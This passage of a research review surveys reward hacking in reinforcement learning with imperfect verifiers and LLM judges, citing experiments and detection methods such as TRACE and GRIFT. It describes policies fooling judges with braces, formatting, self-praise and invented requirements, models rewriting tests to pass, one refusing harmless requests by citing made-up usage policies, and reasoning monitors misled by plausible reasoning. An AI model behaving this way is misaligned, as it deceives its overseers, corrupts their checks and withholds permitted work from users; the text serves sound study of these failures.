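The empty opening in the fourth row became common ten steps after the brace and had replaced the brace by the end of the run. The same happened in two of the other five runs. Exposure describes the starting policy, when about a fifth of outputs pass the judge and almost any well-accepted trick beats the average. Once nearly all outputs are braces, the average reward is about 0.69, which is well above the reward for an honest attempt but below the 0.86 for an empty opening. Training therefore shifts toward the pattern that the judge accepts more often, provided the policy still writes it sometimes. In the first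 pair, the empty justification had disappeared from the outputs by then, so the claim of authority was not replaced.

These takeovers move towards the output with the highest average reward, which is where a run with no KL penalty should end according to the formula for the optimal policy. Exposure describes how the run gets there and which exploit a developer is likely to see first.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

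Policies with planted patterns exploited their judges in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones, even though some patterns in the easy runs had exposures of up to 9.4. The advantage formula explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the outputs in a group of eight, each accepted output gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is the usual GRPO advantage, with a standard small-sample correction that the earlier examples left out. Early in training, the judges accepted around 20% of outputs on hard problems and around 64% on easy ones.

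| | Hard problems, q = 0.2 | Easy problems, q = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of an accepted output | √3.5 ≈ 1.87 | √0.49 ≈ 0.70 |

An accepted exploit therefore counts about 2.7 times as much on a hard problem.

A smaller advantage might only have delayed exploitation, but the judge also rejects some exploits, and those get negative advantages. Leaving out the small-sample correction, the average advantage of a pattern is

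(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a brace with an FPR of 63%, this is (0.63 − 0.2)/0.4, or about +1.08, on hard problems. On easy problems it is (0.63 − 0.64)/0.48, or about −0.02, because trying to solve the problem gets about as much reward as the brace. Training therefore doesn't favour the brace there. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average by the pattern's share of outputs, and the result separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974).

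The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But experiments on code also link harder problems to more hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found less hacking when training included easier problems. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse than other orders did.

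Deng and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on the starting policy alone. Across 325 training runs on programming problems, a policy that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. The order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result because they compared patterns within a run, where every pattern faces the same settings, which is easier than comparing one run with another.

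### Random errors and repeatable errors

Some research on verifier errors sounds much more reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the unit-test results. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw, with a fixed probability of inverting every result for that group of outputs. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final score stayed within 1 point of the uncorrupted runs' 89.0, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is considerable, however, and at 20% the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

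Inverting the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If A is an output's correct advantage and p is the probability of inversion, the average is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, this leaves the advantage at 60% of its correct value, with the same sign. The policy learns from a weaker signal, but the errors don't favor any particular kind of output.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and as systematic if it depends on anything else about the question or the output. By this definition, a judge that accepts 63% of braces and hardly any other wrong answers makes systematic errors, even though its verdict on any one brace is unpredictable. Unlike random errors, these can be exploited by a policy that learns to write more braces.

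Plesner and colleagues state that their corrupted tests don't model persistent blind spots. They also tried two real judge models, with one run each. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked early at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. That looks like over-optimisation, though they didn't identify an exploit.

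Egashira and colleagues compared both kinds of error on the same task, adding long decimal numbers. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. They then made the verifier accept any output that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

The difference comes from what the policy writes along with each word. Outputs that began with "Certainly" mostly solved the sum correctly, so the policy kept much of its arithmetic ability. To earn the reward for "python", the policy wrote something that looked like code and then made up its result. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with other phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse. If the phrase accompanied good answers, accuracy levelled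 off too early. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear.

A model can also take longer to exploit a judge's preference for a feature when that feature tends to appear in bad answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the same bonus to a judge's score for one of four features, such as self-praise or particular words, on two sets of tasks. Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. They learned sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers. In the other two combinations, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

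*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows theoretically that two effects determine whether incorrect answers make up a growing share of the accepted outputs. The first is that changes that make correct answers more likely can also make these incorrect answers more or less likely, which can speed up their growth or reverse it. The second always pushes their share up and becomes stronger as that share rises, so an exploit that gets past its early stages tends to accelerate.

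A judge with a lower overall error rate can even produce a worse policy. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When they made it accept such errors on only one side, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained policy was worse. The policy had probably learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Wong and colleagues saw something similar with monitors that penalise hacking. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy.

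A systematic error doesn't always become an exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on programming problems with about three tests each, few enough that some wrong programs always pass. A second set of runs used about 100 different tests per problem. After 400 steps, the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on new problems, and the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones hadn't grown. Zhang confirmed that nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs had real bugs. But a bug that passes the tests for one problem usually doesn't help on the next, whereas a brace works on every problem. The earlier small multiplication experiment showed the same contrast between shared errors and problem-specific ones.

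### How exploits get into the starting policy

Which mistakes a model learns to exploit depends on what it already writes, and training data can change that by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle to study this in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can therefore solve the puzzle, make the target easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

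Eight models went through reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward, and only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, including about 190 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had got stuck and cheated.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within about 100 steps and ended up cheating on more than 96% of the puzzles, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

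In a second experiment, three smaller models were fine-tuned on sets that always had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models were slowest to start cheating when the share was 5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only the timing, and the cheating rate always reached about 80%. The cheating rate of Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at around half with the higher ones.

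The fine-tuning may also have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, always changed the target. Both tricks pass the verifier every time, so the reward did not favor either one. The models also differ in size, but the result is consistent with an effect of fine-tuning if each model settled on the trick it was already more likely to write.

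When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

### How far the predictions reach

Lyu and colleagues tested a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it, so they are not fully independent. The two-pattern runs add six more starting points, but only three pairs of patterns and two judges.

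Planting the patterns is the most artificial part of these experiments. Without it, the policy never exploited a judge within 300 steps. But the 7-billion-parameter policy that exploited the fine-tuned mathematics judge came to produce braces and random characters without anyone planting them. Experiments with planted patterns can't show how a pattern that almost never appears becomes frequent enough to matter.

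Exposure also has to be calculated for a particular pattern, and all 14 patterns were already known from earlier work. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 outputs for each estimate. If a listed pattern appears in none of them, its starting exposure is probably below 0.19. The sample doesn't give an exposure for a trick that isn't on the list, and a larger policy may find such a trick.

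## Judges and rubrics for open-ended writing

A story or a piece of medical advice usually has no reference answer, so the judge has to assess its quality directly. Exploits are also harder to spot than in mathematics, where a lone brace is clearly not a solution. The surface markers of good writing, such as length, confident phrasing and tidy formatting, also appear in honest work.

Some exploits are still crude. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training on rubric scores raised a small Qwen3 model's score for repeated phrases in creative writing from 11.51 to 13.58. Models trained on their own verdicts sometimes put stray non-English tokens in the middle of a story.

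A policy can still improve when its judge prefers longer responses. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three judges as sources of rubric rewards. One of them, a Claude Sonnet model, had this preference, so the policy trained with it hit the token limit more often. All three policies improved by similar amounts, although a Sonnet model also did the final evaluation and may have had the same preference.

### Formatting that raised a judge's score

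Style can mislead a judge even when the judge has a reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that came up by accident in one of 16 training runs; the other 15 looked normal. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Around step 400, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

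Su then examined responses to 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of them, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Of the accepted responses, 85% didn't contain it. (Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but the table shows that it is a share of all responses. Su also doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted so many fewer of these responses than the 95% in the training curves.)

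The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 55% of its responses included a made-up section of background context. GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA responses five more times and accepted 32% to 34% of them each time, so its errors were repeatable.

To test whether formatting caused the errors, Su had other models add structure to existing responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o then judged the new versions.

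| Model (SimpleQA) | Original responses | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers whatever they contain. That is probably right, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of the questions and may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. The larger gains with GPT-5 would also fit that explanation. Counting the reference answers again after reformatting would show how much of the gain came from corrections.

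The team later replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line instruction to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. Su reports no reward hacking in many runs since then. However, only one of the 16 original runs exploited the old prompt, so the new one may be less robust than those later runs suggest.

### Biases planted in a rubric judge

An ordinary judge may have several preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem in CHERRL, the environment behind their experiments with planted biases. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores a response against a rubric, and another checks for one chosen feature. The reward is

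reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. A mediocre answer that scores 0.4 and praises itself therefore earns 0.9, more than a good answer that scores 0.8 and doesn't. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

The table covers the six runs in which the policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and weaker answers during the first 60 steps. For example, if 20% of good answers and 30% of weaker ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.3/0.7), or about 0.58. The last column gives scores on IFBench for instruction following and on HealthBench for medical advice.

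| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploited from | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical advice | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
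| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Self-praise was the last marker to appear, after step 400, but it lowered both scores the most.

Once a policy discovered a bias, it usually exploited that bias more and more within the next 100 steps. The format bias spread much more slowly, probably because the required format was hard to produce. When asked directly for the format, the starting model succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't speed up the spread.

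Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge. The self-praising policy from the instruction tasks was much worse at following instructions than the policy trained without a bias, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the unbiased policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features. The self-praising medical policy, however, did worse on Arena-Hard as well.

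### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' existing flaws rather than flaws planted for an experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, and each question had its own rubric. The reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the judge awarded.

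GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same criteria but never supplied the reward. On the starting policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the judge had rejected at the previous checkpoint but now accepted. They then calculated

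exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Judge used for reward | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

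The exploitation rate could rise even if the policy learned no new exploits. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, many newly accepted criteria may be borderline ones on which the judge's verdict keeps changing. But other measurements point to exploitation. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy improved to the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in the medical exploitation rate.

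Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split when training Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the gold judge. On difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

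### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe why each mistake happened, then grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented and use the criterion "advises against ibuprofen with warfarin and explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding".

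| Mistake | Share of cases | Example of a response that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | It advises against ibuprofen but gives no reason |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | It calls the combination "a concern", and the judge fills in the rest |
| Matching only the general topic | 29.4% | It discusses painkillers and blood thinners in general terms |

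The judge's prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a clearer instruction may not prevent the first kind of mistake. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This suggests training mostly produced more of the mistakes the judges were already making.

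Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The program then computes the policy's average log-probability per token for each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it:

gap = average of (log-probability without rubric − log-probability with rubric)

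If these responses average −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

With the weak judge, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of training and then stalled or widened again. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The weak judge's reward was at or near its highest point at the end of training, so monitoring that reward would not have shown a reason to stop.

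### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained using the strong judge to the original model it started from. Panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but the same models preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without the rubric.

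On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings without the rubric rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The science policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its starting model but won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to checks for errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% for things a response should contain, but lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% for checks for errors or unwanted content.

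Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, of which 18 reward content and two penalise errors. Adding three of the listed facts raises the reward by 0.15. Adding a false statement lowers it by 0.05 if one of the two penalties covers it, and otherwise has no effect. A policy can therefore raise its reward by including every claim that might be on the list, even if some are false.

The trained policies' responses accordingly grew longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is correlational. Judges without a rubric may simply dislike long answers, though that wouldn't explain the rise in incorrect claims. Training on the same prompts with more weight on errors would be a stronger test.

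The self-internalization gap can't reveal this problem because it depends on the same rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason before scoring is another possible remedy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated responses from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of its ratings were used to train smaller Qwen3 judges.

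The judges without reasoning had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate both the gold judge's written reasoning and its scores. They then went through GRPO with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that is three points off earns 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89, and one that gives no valid score earns −1.

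Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies. The policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B and trained for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. For the largest judge, the researchers also tried KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, but none helped.

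xVerify also gave only a verdict, but it resisted exploitation in mathematics. This may be because it had a reference answer, while these judges had only the request and the response.

The gold scores of policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Scores still declined with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. With the larger judges, the proxy and gold scores rose together, so training had worked by the usual test of reward hacking.

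The outputs showed that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited a usage policy it had invented to forbid the request, then added an assessment that praised the refusal. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

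The judges' prompt already told them to give a very low rating to any response crafted to win a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues then rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times, adding rules against this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

### A high rank on a public benchmark

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard's second version, where it compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The table includes another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that picked the better of two responses instead of scoring one at a time.

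| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with paired comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

These scores include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the policy trained with paired comparisons scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. That policy had learned to state requirements that the user never gave and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request and marked down the other response for missing them.

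The two Qwen policies trained with single scores did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. But one successful policy is enough to show that a high rank on the benchmark doesn't guarantee useful writing.

### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu, Yu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why only some of them led to high gold scores. The table shows agreement with the gold judge on separate test examples, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

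| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge didn't predict whether policies trained with it would end up reward hacking. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than any reasoning judge did, but its policies still learned to reward hack. The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement with the gold judge but opposite results.

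The researchers also trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that averaged about 43, 200 or 982 tokens. The version trained on the shortest reasoning led to the most severe reward hacking, and the one trained on the longest led to the highest gold scores.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. But a judge that imitates this reasoning may also acquire the gold judge's weaknesses, so that any output that fools one fools the other. The gold scores are consistent with both explanations, but the invented usage policies are evidence for the second, at least for the Llama policy.

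Choosing a gold judge from a different family may not solve the problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies trained against two larger judges learned exploits that partly fooled a Llama judge, while exploits learned against a smaller judge hardly fooled it. Exploits that work on a strong judge may therefore be more likely to work on other judges.

Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the gold judge shifts its whole score curve up or down by the same amount, so the bias can't make the gold score fall while the training reward rises. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence of trouble, though the judge's errors could also change as the policy does. A rising gold score is much weaker evidence of quality, and the Llama policy shows why someone also needs to read the outputs.

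### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a judge writes out its reasoning, people can check why it reached its verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, and another model matched them with the judge's points, using each point at most once. The resulting score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also made.

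In one example, a user asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance. The experts preferred response B, though they noted that it left out that idea. They also noted that response A never named the game, went over the limit and used hashtags.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and the claim in a heading that the adverts were under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length. A policy could exploit o3-mini by adding such headings to adverts of any length.

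The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. A judge can score low even when its reasons are valid, because it may notice a real flaw that the expert didn't mention. But models with similar accuracy often had very different consistency scores, and o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's.

Training a Qwen3 judge only to pick the right response made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

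Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the verdict (1 or 0) by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasons are. The score is higher when the points that match an expert's come early in the judge's list. If the expert made two points and they match the first and third on the list, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83.

With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.372. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a public test of judges, reached 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. Like the models whose explanations contradict their labels, this judge was not rewarded for making its reasons and verdicts agree.

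They also trained a policy with each judge. The policy trained with the improved judge scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena-Hard, and the other scored 62.0%. An LLM judge also scores this benchmark, so it would be worth checking how much of the gain human readers can see.

### Matched pairs of good and hacked answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that output only a number, with no reasons to inspect. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one. For the 784 professional pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer to introduce one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flaws include fake authority, missing steps in an argument and missing caveats that the answer needed. The hacked answers were on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length can't explain most of the reward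 models' errors.

Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Some had severe weaknesses that don't show in these averages. One model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer in 74.2% of all pairs, but in only 21.4% of those where the caveats had been removed from the hacked answer. A policy trained against this model could get a higher reward by sounding certain.

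HARVE is a way to correct such weaknesses without retraining the reward model. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers h and computes its reward as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each kind of flaw, the researchers average the difference between the hacked and good answers' representations over the pairs that fool the model. Each average gives a direction, and they subtract from w the part that points in these directions, multiplied by a strength α.

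In a simplified example, each answer has two numbers, one for confident tone and one for substance. Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the good answer is (1, 2) and the hacked answer is (3, 2).

| Strength of edit | Weights | Good answer | Hacked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| α = 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1.25 | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At α = 1, tone has no effect, and the two answers tie. Above 1, the model penalises a confident tone, and the good answer wins. The researchers chose α values between 1.10 and 2.50 for the eight models.

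After HARVE, the models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often than before on the flaws it targeted, and 13.7 points more often than after the better of two fine-tuning methods. Liu, Bo and colleagues also write that performance on other flaws improved for all eight models, but their table shows small declines for three.

They didn't use the edited models to train a policy. The chosen edits turn a preference for a marker into a penalty on it, so a policy might learn to exploit the opposite marker, for instance by adding unnecessary caveats.

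## Detecting and preventing exploitation during training

A correction like HARVE removes only the flaws that someone has already found in a reward model. Developers also need to notice when a policy starts to exploit undiscovered flaws, ideally without running a panel of stronger judges at every checkpoint.

### Measuring how early the answer is available

Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). TRACE cuts off the written reasoning in a finished output at different points and forces the model to answer from each one. For math problems, it samples five answers at each cutoff and averages their proxy reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this average plotted against the share of reasoning kept.

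The table shows two made-up outputs that both earn full reward in the end. The average over the five cutoffs approximates the area.

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Exploit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

The second model could have earned most of its reward with only the first fifth of its reasoning, so the rest probably added little to the reward. TRACE flags any score above the average for the model before training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that the model doesn't hack at that stage.

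The researchers tested TRACE on Qwen2.5 models that they had trained with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt for a math problem contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. In a third, it accepted any program containing the keyword "else", which is a pure surface check. An output counted as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. To test for this with the disguised answers, for instance, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a wrong number and checked whether the model failed.

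TRACE outperformed a language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. With answers leaked in the prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on math, while the 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. The monitor did badly because the models wrote plausible reasoning for answers they had copied. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the KL divergence from the starting model distinguished models that hacked from those that didn't.

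A detector with an F1 of 0.6 can score worse than one that flags every output. If half of the outputs are hacks, flagging everything gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. F1 also changes with the share of hacks in the sample, so it's hard to compare across experiments.

TRACE also works only when a model writes reasoning that can be cut short. One small model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning, and neither method could assess it. The guard model discussed earlier would cause the same problem because it writes its label before its explanation. With a yes-or-no label, a forced guess earns half the reward on average at any cutoff, so an honest model's curve starts much higher and is harder to distinguish from a cheating model's.

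### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look inside the model instead. For any output, a program can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that output more likely. Their method, GRIFT, assumes that honest and hacked reasoning produce different gradients even when the text looks similar. It works as follows:

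1. The program picks the five layers of the network that change the model's internal representation the most.
2. It adds a small set of extra weights to those layers and calculates the gradient for those weights only.
3. It compresses the gradient with a fixed random projection and scales it to length 1. The result is the output's fingerprint.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts all the fingerprints into two groups.
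5. A reviewer reads the 16 outputs nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model played the reviewer.

Each output's score depends on its squared distance to the centre of the hacking group, d₋, and to the centre of the honest group, d₊:

score = exp(−d₋) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋))

An output with d₋ = 0.4 and d₊ = 1.2 gets 0.670 / (0.301 + 0.670), or about 0.69, so it is more likely to be a hack than not.

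On logic questions from a law school admission test, GRIFT had an F1 of about 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE and 40% for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. On programming problems, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. The logic questions are the most relevant to this subject because they have so few options that a model can pick the right one after faulty reasoning. GPT-5 labeled which of these outputs were hacks, so the labels contain some errors.

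GRIFT works best early in training. In the math runs, it found hacks from the first checkpoints, when TRACE reached at most 53% and the monitor 43%. But its F1 fell once more than 90% of outputs were hacks, at around step 20, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters less by then. That's true if a team has been checking since the start, but running GRIFT for the first time on a finished model could give a misleading result.

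They also used the scores to choose which outputs to fine-tune a model on, which reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. This result doesn't show what would happen if the score were part of the reward, in which case a policy could learn to produce honest-looking fingerprints.

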